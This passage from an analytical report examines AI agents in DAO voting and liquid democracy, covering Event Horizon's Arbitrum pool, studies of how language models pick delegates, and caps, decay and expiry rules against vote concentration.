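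The case provides no evidence on whether the agents voted better or worse than people would have, because, as with the records of human delegates, there was no comparison vote and usually no right answer.

### After the cut

Voting in the pool continued for about six months. The pool recorded 219 votes on *Constitutional Quorum Threshold Reduction* (2025), which closed in early July, and 385 in *AGV* (2025), a council election that closed on 3 December. A week later, the pool split almost evenly on *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*, a plan to pay delegates for voting, with 187 votes against, 173 in favour and 11 abstentions.

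If the pool had still held 7,000,000 ARB, the winner-takes-all rule would have counted all of it against the plan because of that 14-vote lead. Under proportional voting, the same lead would have produced a net vote of about 264,000 ARB against the plan.

The pool's vote count then fell to one on the quorum proposal of February 2026, two on *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026) in late March, and none on *Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026) in early April. It is more likely that the agents stopped running than that several hundred people independently lost interest within two months. If so, the earlier counts of 200 to 400 votes mostly reflected whether the software was running, and only slightly how many people cared about Arbitrum's decisions.

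### Several agents instead of one pool

Event Horizon's plan for further AI tools led to a dispute about dependence on one provider. A representative of x23.ai, a competitor, wanted Arbitrum to delegate votes to agents from several teams and compare their performance, as another DAO, Optimism, was starting to do. Event Horizon answered that nobody was stopping other teams from building their own tools. This was true, but a team without delegated votes could hardly have competed with one that had 7,000,000. Another participant preferred several agents with little voting power each, because the DAO could then see where different systems disagreed. Such disagreement would be informative only if the agents ran on sufficiently different models.

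Blockful, a team of developers, designed agents that follow public statements of priorities instead of representing individual members. Each agent applies its statement, called a "bias prompt", together with the DAO's constitution and other documents. Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* reports that its agents had voted on the blockchain in the ENS DAO and given reasons for each vote. For Arbitrum, Blockful planned five agents. It chose the priorities for two of them (funding for public goods and the DAO's long-term survival), and token holders would select the other three sets of priorities in a contest. Blockful intended to ask for 1,000,000 ARB per agent.

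Blockful describes the agents' voting as "unbiased", although the agents follow bias prompts. Their advantage is that the bias is public, so someone who wants more money for public goods can choose the agent with that priority, much as they would choose a human delegate with a manifesto. But an agent with 1,000,000 votes is a large delegate like any other, and its prompt leaves a lot of room for interpretation, for example when two proposals are both presented as supporting public goods and the model has to decide which one does.

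### An agent for every member

Voters could use personal agents instead of large delegates. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal voting agents to remedy the concentration of power among delegates. The NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, plans a "digital twin" of each member.

The benefit depends on whether each agent casts its owner's votes separately. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 votes each, and 600 of them support a proposal while 400 oppose it. A pool like Event Horizon's would cast all 100,000 votes in favour, while separate agents would cast 60,000 in favour and 40,000 against. Separate agents would also let busy people vote without enlarging anyone else's block. But they would not reduce the inequality in token holdings, which causes much of the concentration in DAOs.

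Critics of Event Horizon in the Arbitrum forum raised objections that apply to personal agents in general. One delegate wrote that nobody can guarantee an agent will choose what its owner would have chosen, and that people, unlike agents, are responsible for their mistakes. Others argued that the important work happens in conversations before a vote, so small holders who leave everything to an agent add little. This second objection weakens the hope that agents will bring new ideas into a DAO more than the hope that they will reduce delegates' power, because a holder who delegates to a stranger instead also takes no part in those conversations.

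The apparent shutdown in Event Horizon's pool points to a more practical risk. If most members used agents from the same provider, a technical fault or a decision to close the service could remove their votes all at once. A DAO that relied on those votes for its quorum might then be unable to decide anything, including what to do about the missing agents.

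## AI agents that choose delegates or pass votes on

Event Horizon's agents cast their own votes within the pool. An agent could instead choose a delegate for its owner, or receive votes and pass them on. Whether this concentrates power depends more on whether many agents choose the same delegate than on how well each agent chooses. A thousand agents that all choose the same excellent delegate would concentrate power more than a thousand that each choose a different bad one.

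### Sticking with an early favourite

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models choose between two unfamiliar delegates. In each of 50 rounds, a model had to hand a sum such as 24 × 3 to one of two simulated peers. One peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model saw only each peer's number of attempts and correct answers. The researchers told it that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try. They ran the test 30 times each with GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

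For comparison, they used a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the peer with the highest value of

success rate + √(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the round and *n* is the number of times it has tried that peer. Suppose that by round 20 it has tried one peer 18 times, with 12 right answers, and the other twice, with one right answer. The scores are 1.07 and 1.72, so UCB goes back to the neglected peer despite its lower success rate.

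UCB mostly chose the better peer but occasionally tried the other. The language models tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs that peer was the worse one.

A model with good judgement could still prefer the worse peer, because even after 25 trials of each, the better one would be ahead only about three times in four. The models' mistake was to stop testing. Suppose a model tries each peer once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate. There is a 20 percent chance that the better peer gets its first sum wrong and the worse peer gets its first sum right. The better peer's success rate is then zero, and the worse peer's can never fall to zero, so the model never tries the better peer again.

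GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer too early. Qwen frequently gave nearly all the sums to peer A, even when A was right only 10 percent of the time and B 50 percent. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to early results. But A would be right and B wrong on their first attempts only 5 percent of the time, so a preference for whichever peer is listed first seems at least as likely an explanation. Swapping the labels would show which explanation is right.

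The researchers also tested ways to help Qwen choose between two peers, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Without help, Qwen favoured the worse peer at the end of half the runs, which is no better than chance. With the UCB formula in its instructions, this happened in 23 percent of runs. When ordinary software calculated the scores and Qwen only had to read them, it never happened. A platform could therefore correct this weakness with ordinary software, provided that agents find out whether their delegates were right. Agents in the test found out after every round, but members of a DAO or a party may never find out.

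### Groups of models that consult one another

Choi and colleagues also had four models (GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answer difficult questions together. In each of three rounds, every model consulted one peer and could then revise its own answer. The researchers compared the models' own choices of peer with random choices, a fixed neighbour and MACE, their own algorithm. Like UCB, MACE favours peers it is uncertain about, but it also takes into account how much their answers differ. It learned from the first half of each question set and applied the results to the second half.

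The table shows the four models' average accuracy after the last round:

| Who chose the peer | Science, first half | Science, second half | Mathematics, first half | Mathematics, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 54% | 58% | 65% | 68% |
| The models themselves | 43% | 46% | 62% | 60% |
| Chance | 47% | 44% | 56% | 58% |
| Nobody (fixed neighbour) | 46% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

The models' own choices were somewhat better than chance in mathematics and no better than chance overall in science. They were worse than chance in another test, where ten copies of Qwen each received one of ten passages and only two passages were relevant. The relevant passages went to different copies each time, so no peer was reliably useful, but the copies often kept choosing the same one.

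The researchers' most striking example is less convincing. GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions on the science questions. The researchers describe this as fixation on an arbitrary early favourite, but Qwen was the best peer GPT-5 had at the start, with 35 percent of its answers right, compared with 28 percent for Llama and 10 percent for Mistral.

When the group consisted of four stronger OpenAI models, MACE's lead in the second half of the science questions shrank from about 12 percentage points to four. Choi and colleagues suggest that choosing the wrong peer matters less when all the peers are good. They tested no current frontier models, so newer models may also choose better.

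### From a favourite to a super-voter

Agents that stick with their favourite delegate create a super-voter only if many of them have the same favourite. Suppose 1,000 personal agents must choose between Ada, who is right 60 percent of the time, and Emma, who is right 50 percent. Each agent looks at one past decision by each of them, picks whoever did better, tosses a coin if they tie, and never reconsiders.

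If every agent looks at different decisions, about 550 choose Ada and 450 choose Emma. If they all look at the same two decisions, there is a 50 percent chance that all 1,000 choose the same person, and in two out of five such cases that person is Emma. A public record of delegates' performance would help agents that study it carefully, but it could lead hasty agents to choose the same delegate.

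A habit shared by many agents could have the same effect without leaving any record. If agents running on the same model all prefer the first name on a list, whoever is listed first gets their votes. Some websites for finding delegates can list those with the most votes first, so this habit would favour delegates who already hold many votes.

Agents may also copy one another, as people do in models of preferential attachment. The two-peer test by Choi and colleagues cannot show whether agents do this, because each AI model chose alone. A better test would let many agents choose and vary whether they can see how many votes each delegate already has.

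### Delegating to similar reasoning

Agents could also judge a potential delegate by its arguments instead of its record. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* tests a version of this idea with a single small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question 128 times and writes out its reasoning each time. The algorithm divides the answers into 16 groups of eight, and each group supports its most common answer.
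2. Each group has one vote and keeps a share of it for the answer it supports. This share is 1 − *H*, where *H* measures how much the group's eight answers disagree. If they are all the same, *H* is 0 and the group keeps its whole vote.
3. The group delegates the rest of its vote to other groups, and gives more to those whose reasoning resembles its own.
4. Each recipient keeps the same share of what it receives as it kept of its own vote, and passes on the rest. This continues until all the votes have settled on answers.

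A vote can split at every step, unlike in ordinary liquid democracy. Delegation cycles are harmless because part of the vote stays behind on each pass around the cycle.

To compare the reasoning, another model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about the same question are very similar, so the algorithm subtracts the average of their lists before comparing them. Without this step, delegation was no better than majority voting.

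The researchers used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Delegation got 42.2 percent right and majority voting 40.7 percent. On the 8,099 questions where no answer had the support of at least 12 groups, they got 30.2 and 28.0 percent right. Delegation was right and the majority wrong on 366 of these questions, and the reverse was true on 185. No method of choosing among the groups' answers could have exceeded 44.7 percent overall, because no group supported the right answer on the remaining questions.

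This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison favours delegation in two ways. The researchers counted every tied majority vote as wrong, so delegation gained some questions just by breaking ties. They also took the majority of the 16 groups rather than of the 128 answers. If nine groups favour one answer by five to three and the other seven unanimously favour another, the first answer wins even though only 45 of the 128 answers support it. It is therefore unclear whether delegation would beat a simple count of all the answers.

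### When delegation overturns a majority

The researchers also worked out when their algorithm reverses a majority. Suppose *k* groups support the leading answer and *m* support its rival, with *n* groups in total. Let *r* be the amount of voting weight a group delegates divided by the amount it keeps, and let λ be the fraction of the delegated part that goes to the other side. If 1 stands for the leading side and 2 for its rival, the rival wins when

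*n*(*r*₁λ₁ − *r*₂λ₂) > *k* − *m*.

The leading side therefore loses if it delegates much of its weight to its opponents and gets too little back. This condition is exact if all groups on the same side behave alike. Real groups do not, but the condition still predicted the algorithm's choice on 96.5 percent of the 7,688 contested questions where one of the two leading answers won.

On one philosophy question, ten groups supported a wrong answer and six supported the right one. The ten groups, which had reached their answer by different arguments, kept 29 percent of their votes and passed 53 percent of the rest to the six. The six, which had used similar arguments, kept 33 percent and passed 48 percent of the rest to the ten. The left side of the condition is about 5.4, which exceeds the wrong answer's initial lead of four, so the right answer wins. In the full calculation, it won by 8.9 votes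 to 7.1.

The condition does not depend on which answer is right, so the algorithm can also favour the wrong side. On an engineering question, seven groups supported the right answer and seven others supported the same wrong answer. The wrong answer won because the groups supporting it disagreed less internally and kept more of their votes. A large majority is safe only if its members are confident enough to keep enough of their votes. With a lead of 12 to 4, for instance, delegation cannot reverse the result if the 12 keep at least two thirds of their votes.

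All 16 groups in this experiment used the same model. If agents running different models delegated in this way, similar reasoning could be a misleading basis for choosing a delegate. Copies of one model would probably reason alike and delegate mostly to one another, while agents with more varied reasoning might send part of their votes to the copies. A popular model could then gain more influence than its share of users would give it.

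### Earlier delegation among classifiers

Researchers had already applied liquid democracy to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. Armstrong and Larson used it to save computing time in *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* (2024). They trained 350 classifiers on a little data at a time. After each step, the least accurate classifiers delegated to more accurate ones and dropped out of training, until ten remained or the data ran out.

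Armstrong and Larson spread delegations among several classifiers, because the most accurate one would soon have held most of the weight if it had received them all. Under the rule that generally worked best, a classifier was more likely to receive a delegation if it was much more accurate than the delegator, and less likely if its final delegate already had a lot of weight. This raised accuracy from 86 to 91 percent on a set of emails, with a fifth as much training, but lowered it from 87 to 84 percent on data about online shoppers. The rule resembles Gölz and colleagues' proposal to send votes to the less powerful of two delegates, and it suggests that software agents may also need a reason to avoid popular delegates. But classifiers don't represent anyone, so nobody loses their say when a classifier transfers its vote.

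### Chains of tasks and chains of votes

AI agents increasingly pass tasks to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for keeping these chains of delegation safe, but have not tested the rules. If agent A gave a task to B, and B gave part of it to C, B would check C's work and send A a signed report on it, and A would judge how reliably B checks. If C made a costly mistake, A would hold B responsible, and B could then seek compensation from C.

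Many of these rules do not work for votes:

| | A task passes from A to B to C | A vote passes from A to B to C |
|---|---|---|
| What C receives | only the permissions it needs for its part | the votes of both A and B |
| Whether B can check the result | often, for example by running a test | rarely, because few votes have a known right answer |
| Who answers for a mistake | C to B, and B to A | usually nobody |
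| What limits C's load | the time and money each task takes | nothing, since 10,000 votes take no more work than one |

The last difference matters most for concentration. A popular agent that takes on too many tasks becomes slow or expensive, which gives others a reason to choose a different one, but a popular delegate can cast any number of votes with no extra time or expense.

Some of the proposals could still help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in advance in case the first one fails. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021) analyse a similar idea for votes in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*. Permissions that narrow with each step could also apply to votes. An owner could let an agent delegate a vote on one topic only, or forbid the delegate to pass it on.

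The most useful idea for votes may be the "liability firebreak" proposed by Tomašev and colleagues. At certain points in a delegation chain, an agent must either accept responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent can hardly compensate its owner for a bad vote, but it could ask the owner before the vote moves beyond the delegate the owner knows. Too many requests would defeat the purpose, because people who receive them constantly tend to approve them without reading them.

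### Fast switching

The rest of this section is inference from stated premises rather than a report of findings.

The first premise is that agents can compare delegates and switch between them at any time with almost no effort. People seldom do this, so a delegate who stops paying attention may keep people's votes for years. If agents noticed the inattention, the delegate could lose those votes within minutes. An unknown delegate could also gain thousands of votes so soon before a count that no human would have time to object.

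*Liquid Ensemble Selection for Continual Learning* (Blair, Armstrong and Larson, 2024) suggests that fast correction can work. In its experiment, classifiers learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits they saw changed abruptly from time to time. After each change, the accuracy of the classifier in charge dropped, the others withdrew their delegations, and another one took over. At the end, the group recognised 43 percent of all digits. A group in which every classifier learned from all the data recognised only 19 percent, because it had forgotten the earlier digits. But the classifiers had the right answers for every batch of data, which gave them a clear signal of when to switch.

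When agents get little feedback, switching delegates quickly could mean following whichever delegate has been lucky. Suppose nine delegates are each right 60 percent of the time, and every agent moves to the one with the best record over the last ten decisions. There is an 81 percent chance that at least one delegate was right eight times or more, and that delegate will look much better than the rest. One delegate always has all the agents' votes, although it may be a different one each month. The group is therefore right 60 percent of the time, whereas a majority vote of nine independent delegates with equal weights would be right 73 percent of the time.

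Speed therefore makes concentration worse if agents react to popularity or to the same short record, but helps correct it if they react to reliable evidence of quality. Tomašev and colleagues foresee a related problem, that agents might pass tasks back and forth between barely suitable candidates. They suggest waiting periods and rising fees for frequent changes. A waiting period for votes would slow a sudden rush to one delegate, but it would also delay leaving a bad one.

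### Absent owners

The second premise is that people who leave voting to an agent rarely step in themselves. If so, their right to take a vote back does little to limit a delegate's power, as with members who no longer log in.

An agent has time to read every proposal and could vote directly for its owner whenever the delegate seemed likely to go against the owner's wishes. It might not need a delegate at all, since lack of time is one of the main reasons to delegate. If most agents voted directly, few delegations would accumulate, and the main danger would be errors that agents share. The concern about absent owners therefore applies mainly to agents that delegate by default, perhaps because reading every proposal costs their provider money or because they judge a specialist better informed.

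An experiment could test the argument about switching. Groups of 100 agents would answer a long series of questions with known answers, and could vote directly or delegate. Halfway through, the most popular delegate would become less accurate without warning. The researchers would vary four conditions independently:

- whether agents can switch after every question or only after every tenth
- whether they can see how many votes each delegate has
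- whether they share a record of past results or each have their own
- whether they all run on the same model

They would also shuffle the list of delegates for each agent, so that a preference for the first name would not distort the results. The main measurements would be the largest share of the votes held by any one delegate, how quickly the failing delegate lost votes, and how accurate the group was compared with the same agents voting directly. If the argument is right, frequent switching should help most when agents have separate records and cannot see vote counts, and do the most harm when they share a short record or can see who is popular.

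Measuring how often owners step in requires a separate trial with people, run over months and on decisions they care about. Some of their agents would choose delegates who occasionally vote against the owner's stated wishes. The researchers would count how many owners noticed and took their vote back, with and without a notification before each vote.

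## Limits on weight and decay along chains

A platform can reduce the power of super-voters by limiting how many votes one delegate may hold, or by making delegated votes count for less with each step along a chain or as the delegation ages. These rules differ in whose votes they reduce, and some are much easier to evade than others.

### A central algorithm with a cap

The impossibility theorem of Kahng and colleagues covers only rules that voters apply separately, without seeing how many others have chosen the same expert. A central authority can see this, so the researchers designed an algorithm called GreedyCap, which assigns delegates as follows:

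1. It finds the member to whom the most people could delegate, meaning people who know that member and are less competent by at least the margin α.
2. It gives the member these people's votes until the member's weight, own vote included, reaches a cap *C*.
3. It sets the delegate and these delegators aside and starts again with everybody else.

Nobody loses their vote. Anyone whose vote would put a delegate over the cap stays in the pool and may get another suitable delegate in a later round. If none is found, they cast their own vote.

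GreedyCap requires a complete map of who knows whom and, for each connection, whether one person's competence exceeds the other's by the margin, but it does not require anyone's exact competence. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) describes a more ambitious algorithm that centrally determines every delegation and its weight. To run it, the authority would have to know how accurate each member is.

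GreedyCap does no harm in large groups under two conditions. The cap must grow with the group size *n*, but more slowly than √(log *n*), and every competence must lie between some β and 1 − β, so that nobody is certain to be right or wrong. Without the second condition, even a cap of two can do harm. In Kahng and colleagues' example, the members who are always right outnumber those who are always wrong by one. Of the two remaining members, one is right a third of the time and the other two thirds. If everyone votes, the group succeeds when either of these two is right, which happens 78 percent of the time. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the group succeeds only 67 percent of the time.

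The proof deals separately with lopsided and close votes. If a direct vote would be lopsided, either the group would almost certainly have failed even without delegation, or the cap keeps chance from overturning a comfortable majority. In a close vote, each delegation adds at least α to the expected number of right votes, so the group gains a safe lead if many people delegate. If few do, the cap ensures that their delegations hardly change how much the result varies.

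The limit on growth is very strict, since √(log *n*) is only 3.7 for a million voters, using natural logarithms. Berinsky and colleagues' theorem allows weights up to √*n*, or 1,000, but assumes that delegation raises average competence by a fixed amount. GreedyCap's guarantee must also cover networks where hardly anyone delegates and there is little improvement to offset the extra risk.

GreedyCap creates no chains, because a delegate who has left the pool cannot delegate. But the proof relies only on the cap and on each delegation going to someone more competent, so the guarantee appears to extend to a platform where members choose their own delegates and chains can form, as long as the platform enforces the cap and returns surplus votes to owners who cast them. The platform would not need any information about competence, but its members would still have to recognise more competent delegates.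 Kahng and colleagues expect the result to hold despite some bad choices if delegation still raises average competence by a constant amount.

### What to do with 30 surplus votes

Suppose 100 members vote on a question with a right answer, and the cap is 10 votes per person. Thirty-nine members delegate to Ada, so she has 40 votes including her own, 30 over the cap. The other 60 vote directly. Ada and ten of the direct voters are experts who are right 80 percent of the time. Everyone else is right 60 percent of the time, and all err independently.

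| What happens to the 30 votes | Votes counted | Ada's share | Effective number of delegates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps them (no cap) | 100 | 40% | 6.0 | 80% |
| The platform cancels them | 70 | 14% | 30.6 | 96% |
| Their owners get them back, and all 30 vote | 100 | 10% | 52.6 | 98% |
| Their owners get them back, and 10 vote | 80 | 12.5% | 37.6 | 97% |
| Each of the ten other experts gets three | 100 | 10% | 32.3 | 99% |

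Most of the improvement comes from preventing Ada from deciding alone, and even cancelling the votes achieves this. On a question of taste, though, cancelling votes can let a minority win. Suppose Ada, her 39 delegators and 15 direct voters want a blue stairwell, and the other 45 want a green one. Blue has 55 supporters, but after the platform cancels 30 of their votes, green wins by 45 to 25.

Returning the votes is fairer, but many people delegate because they have no time to vote. Second choices keep these people represented, and the result depends on whom they name. If the 30 votes went to ten ordinary members instead of ten experts, accuracy would be about 95 percent, no better than if the platform cancelled the votes. If all 30 people named the same second choice, that person could accept only nine votes, and the platform would need a third choice for the other 21.

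The platform also has to decide which 30 votes are surplus. If it turns away latecomers, Ada's opponents could fill her nine places early and then vote directly at the last minute, when her real supporters have already gone elsewhere. A random draw prevents this. The platform could also accept all 39 delegations and count each as 9/39 of a vote, but everyone who delegated to Ada would lose most of their influence. With chains, the platform may also have to split bundles of votes, for example if Ben wants to pass on twelve and Ada has room for five.

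### Objections to caps

A cap overrides people's choices, since thirty members who trust Ada must find someone else. Butterworth and Booth nevertheless regard a limit on weight as a sensible constraint. They argue that with such a limit and a minimum number of final delegates, harmful patterns of delegation would persist only in small parts of a large network, where the jury theorem makes them harmless. Their argument requires that final delegates are right more than half the time on average and err independently. Another defence of caps is that Ada's 40 votes affect all 100 members, so people other than her delegators also have an interest in where those votes go. This defence is strongest when the question has a right answer. If 40 people simply want what Ada wants, sending their votes to someone else does not improve accuracy.

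In the 2021 version of their work, Berinsky and colleagues object that central control over delegations would mean "a fundamental rethinking" of current practice. Their objection applies more to GreedyCap, which chooses people's delegates for them, than to a platform that only stops accepting votes for Ada once she has ten.

A more practical objection is that people can evade a cap by copying a delegate's vote. Gölz and colleagues, citing the developers of LiquidFeedback, reject caps for this reason and prefer to let people name several delegates. Under a cap, anyone the platform stops from delegating to Ada can look up her ballot and cast the same one, so she keeps her influence but the delegation graph no longer shows it.

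The seriousness of this problem depends on how much effort members will make. To copy Ada's ballot, a member must log in for every vote, after she has published her choice and before voting closes. According to Butterworth and Booth, only about 10 percent of the German Pirate Party's registered users eventually remained active. Most of the others would probably not have copied anybody's ballot, so a cap would have reduced the super-voters' power, but many votes would have been lost. An AI agent can copy a ballot every time with almost no effort from the member. If the 30 members whose delegations Ada cannot accept have agents that do this, she controls 40 votes again, and all 30 copies look like independent direct votes.

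Ada could also split her votes among several identities. If three of her delegators agree to accept nine delegations each and vote as she does, four accounts will have ten votes each, all within the cap. The effective number of delegates rises from 6.0 to 21.7, although Ada still controls 40 votes and the group is still right only 80 percent of the time. A party that checks its members' identities can stop her from inventing the three people, but it can hardly stop her from recruiting them. In most DAOs, she would not need accomplices, because votes belong to tokens and anyone can open more addresses.

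### Votes that fade with distance

Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2011), in *Viscous Democracy for Social Networks*, propose that a vote should lose weight each time it is delegated. They designed this for large online communities, where people have many weak ties. They argue that you may trust your own delegate, but you do not know how many times your vote will be passed on, or whether you would trust your delegate's delegate.

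Under their rule, a vote that reaches the final delegate from *d* steps away counts as *a*ᵈ, where *a* is a fixed factor between 0 and 1. The final delegate's weight is the sum of these values, including *a*⁰ = 1 for the delegate's own vote. With *a* at 0.8, four voters give these totals:

- In a star, three people delegate directly to Ada, and her weight is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4.
- In a chain, Dev delegates to Carla, Carla to Ben and Ben to Ada, and her weight is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.952.

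If *a* is close to 1, the system is almost ordinary liquid democracy, and if it is close to 0, only direct votes count.

Decay limits the weight gained from a long chain much more than the weight gained from many direct delegators. With *a* at 0.8, the final delegate in a single chain can never have a weight of more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, however long the chain is, but someone with 1,000 direct delegators has a weight of 801.

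Decay also reduces everyone else's weight, so a super-voter's share of the vote falls less than their weight. In the growth model from earlier, with 1,000 members and 90 percent of newcomers delegating at random, the founder can expect about 521 votes without decay. When *a* is 0.8, the founder's expected weight drops by 70 percent, to about 158. But the group's total also drops, to about 459, so the founder still has roughly a third of the votes counted.

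The missing weight comes from people who delegate. Dev's vote counts for about half as much in the chain as it would if he voted himself. Six people in a chain have a combined weight of 3.69, so four people who vote directly can outvote them. The factor can also decide a close result. In the housing cooperative's vote on the boiler, Ada, at the end of a chain of four, wins against two direct voters only if *a* is above about 0.54. Whoever sets the factor should therefore do so before anyone knows how people will vote.

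People may respond to decay by shortening their chains. If Carla and Dev delegate directly to Ada, their votes count for 0.8 each, and Ada's weight rises from 2.952 to 3.4. This supports Grossi and Nitsche's warning that penalties on chains could strengthen well-known delegates.

Bersetche (2022), in *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation*, points out that delegating to someone should have the same effect as copying how that person uses their own vote. With decay, this is only approximately true, since Dev gains by copying Carla's choice of Ben instead of delegating to her. But Bersetche also found that, in a model where people can divide their votes among several delegates, a penalty on long chains guarantees that a Nash equilibrium exists. Ordinary liquid democracy has no such guarantee. Any penalty above zero is enough, even a loss of 1 percent per step, which would hardly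 weaken a super-voter. This result therefore supports a slight decay, but not one strong enough to spread power.

### When decay makes decisions more accurate

Boldi and colleagues simulated elections among computer scientists and among users of a microblogging site. The winners were plausible representatives of their communities, but the simulations did not test whether decay improves decisions. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2024) tested this for questions with one right and one wrong answer.

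In one of their examples, A is at the end of a chain of five people, while B and C have one delegator each. A is right 90 percent of the time, and B and C 80 percent. Without decay, A has five of the nine votes and decides alone, so the group is right 90 percent of the time. If *a* is below 0.848, B and C together outweigh A. Any two of the three can then decide, and accuracy rises to 92.8 percent. But if B and C are right only 40 percent of the time, the same decay lowers accuracy from 90 to 59 percent. (The paper gives 77 percent, which does not follow from its own numbers.)

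A moderate decay factor can also give better accuracy than either extreme. In another example, six final delegates are each at the centre of a star of five people and are right 80 percent of the time. Three others are each at the end of a chain of 30 and are right half the time. Without decay, the chains hold three quarters of the votes, and the group does little better than chance. If delegated votes count for nothing, all nine final delegates have equal weight, and accuracy is 91 percent. It reaches 94 percent if *a* is between 0.25 and 0.5, because each good delegate then has more weight than each bad one. At 0.5, a star is worth 3 votes and a chain about 2. This result depends on the example putting the bad delegates at the ends of the long chains, which could just as well lead to the best experts.

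Armstrong and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 voters on random networks, with several rules for choosing a delegate. They tried 21 values of *a*, from 0 to 1, and estimated each accuracy from 1,000 simulated votes. No decay was usually best when average competence was below 50 percent. When it was above 50 percent, the best value of *a* was often between 0 and 0.5. The best value improved accuracy by up to 10 to 20 percent over ordinary liquid democracy, though much less when competence followed an exponential distribution. Seven real networks, including a karate club, a group of dolphins and a worm's nervous system, gave similar results, but none of them represented delegations.

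A factor of 0.5 or less is drastic, since it removes at least half of every delegated vote. When the best factor is close to 0, the group does best if delegators in effect abstain. The comparison also leaves out the more obvious alternative of having everyone vote. By the jury theorem, this would usually be enough for a large group to decide correctly if its average competence is above 50 percent. The simulations are therefore good evidence that decay can repair some of the damage done by super-voters, but weak evidence that a platform should combine delegation with decay. They also assume that nobody changes delegates in response to the rule.

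Average competence was the best predictor of the right decay factor, but a platform rarely knows whether its members are right more than half the time on a particular question. If it guesses wrong, decay can do harm. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that the rule departs from "one person, one vote" and may be unsuitable where equality is essential. They recommend it for uses such as predicting a share price or running a collective investment fund.

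### The same formula without lost votes

The expected weight defined by Grossi and colleagues has the same form as Boldi and colleagues' rule, but its factor is the probability that a member does not vote directly. If that probability is 0.8, Ada can expect to cast 3.4 votes in the star and 2.952 in the chain, the same as under the decay rule. The decay rule discards the remaining 0.6 votes in the star and 1.048 in the chain, but under expected weight the members who vote directly cast them, so the total is still four.

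A platform whose members often vote directly therefore already has a kind of decay that takes no influence from anyone. If it adds the formal rule, it discounts delegations twice. If members delegate with probability 0.8 and *a* is also 0.8, Ada's expected weight falls to 2.92 in the star and 2.31 in the chain. Decay makes a larger difference where members rarely vote directly, but there it takes weight from people who are unlikely to notice.

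### Delegations that expire

Delegations that their owners have forgotten may need limits most. A platform could end every delegation after a fixed term unless the owner renews it, or end it when the owner has not logged in for some time. It could also reduce the vote's weight gradually. If a delegated vote lost half its weight each year, for example, it would count for one eighth of a vote after three years.

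If only four of Ada's 39 delegators still follow what she does and the other 35 delegations expire, her weight falls from 40 to 5. Expiry reduces her weight as a cap would, but it spares the delegations of people who are still paying attention, so a delegate with 39 attentive supporters could keep all of them. In Ada's case, 35 votes are lost unless reminders bring some of their owners back.

There is little evidence on how expiry works in practice. The German Pirate Party's platform labelled users inactive after 180 days without a login. Butterworth and Booth report that delegated votes rose to about 80 percent of the total as the number of active users fell. But they do not report whether inactive users' delegations lapsed, so these figures cannot show the effect of expiry.

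Arbitrum withdrew most of the votes in Event Horizon's pool early, which is at least an argument for letting delegators end a delegation before its term is up.

There is also little theory to draw on, since a survey by Grossi and colleagues found that most research on liquid democracy treats delegation as a one-time event. A useful trial would give randomly chosen members of a platform six-month delegations and leave everyone else's open-ended. The platform could then compare how many people renewed or switched delegates and how many votes it lost. It should stagger the expiry dates, or a large part of the electorate could drop out on the same day.

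Renewal also helps only if members think about the decision. If they can renew everything with one click, most may keep the same delegate without checking the delegate's record. If an AI agent can renew for its owner, the renewal shows only that the software is still running. The platform would have to ask owners directly, and rarely enough that they read the question.

### One model behind many accounts

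Caps and decay can both fail to limit AI delegates. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people rely on the same language model and the other 400 vote directly. AI accounts have no votes of their own, and the cap cancels any votes above it. The table shows how many votes the model controls under each rule.

| How people use the model | No limit | Cap of 10 per account | Decay with *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
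| 600 people delegate to one AI account | 600 | 10 | 480 |
| 600 people delegate to 60 AI accounts, ten to each | 600 | 600 | 480 |
| 600 people each have a personal agent that votes for them | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The cap works only if the company behind the model uses a single account. Opening 60 accounts is easy, and the company may have innocent reasons to do it, such as offering agents with different specialities. Decay does not depend on the number of accounts, but it applies only once to the votes of people who choose the model directly, so the model still has 480 of the 880 votes counted, a majority. The model would lose its majority only if *a* were below two thirds, which would also take more than a third of the vote from everyone who delegates to a human.

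Neither rule affects personal agents, because their owners' votes never move to another account. Expiry would affect them only if the owner's permission for the agent to vote also ran out.

### Caps per operator or per model

A platform could instead cap the total number of votes that depend on one operator (the company that runs the agents) or on one model. This extends Kahng and colleagues' idea to a problem that their model does not include, and their guarantee does not cover it. Boldi and colleagues set the identification of voters aside as a separate technical matter, but a cap of this kind depends on identification:

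| The cap applies to each | What the platform must verify | How to evade the cap |
|---|---|---|
| account | nothing more | open more accounts |
| person | that each account belongs to a different person | recruit allies |
| operator | which company runs each agent, and who owns that company | set up separate companies, or let users run the software themselves |
| model | which model produced each ballot | rename or slightly modify the model, or have people enter its answers by hand |

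A cap per operator is easier to enforce. A platform could let a company's agents vote only if the company registers, declares its owners and signs each ballot with a digital key. The cap would address the danger of one company changing all its agents' instructions at once. But if ten registered companies use the same model, all their agents may still make the same mistakes.

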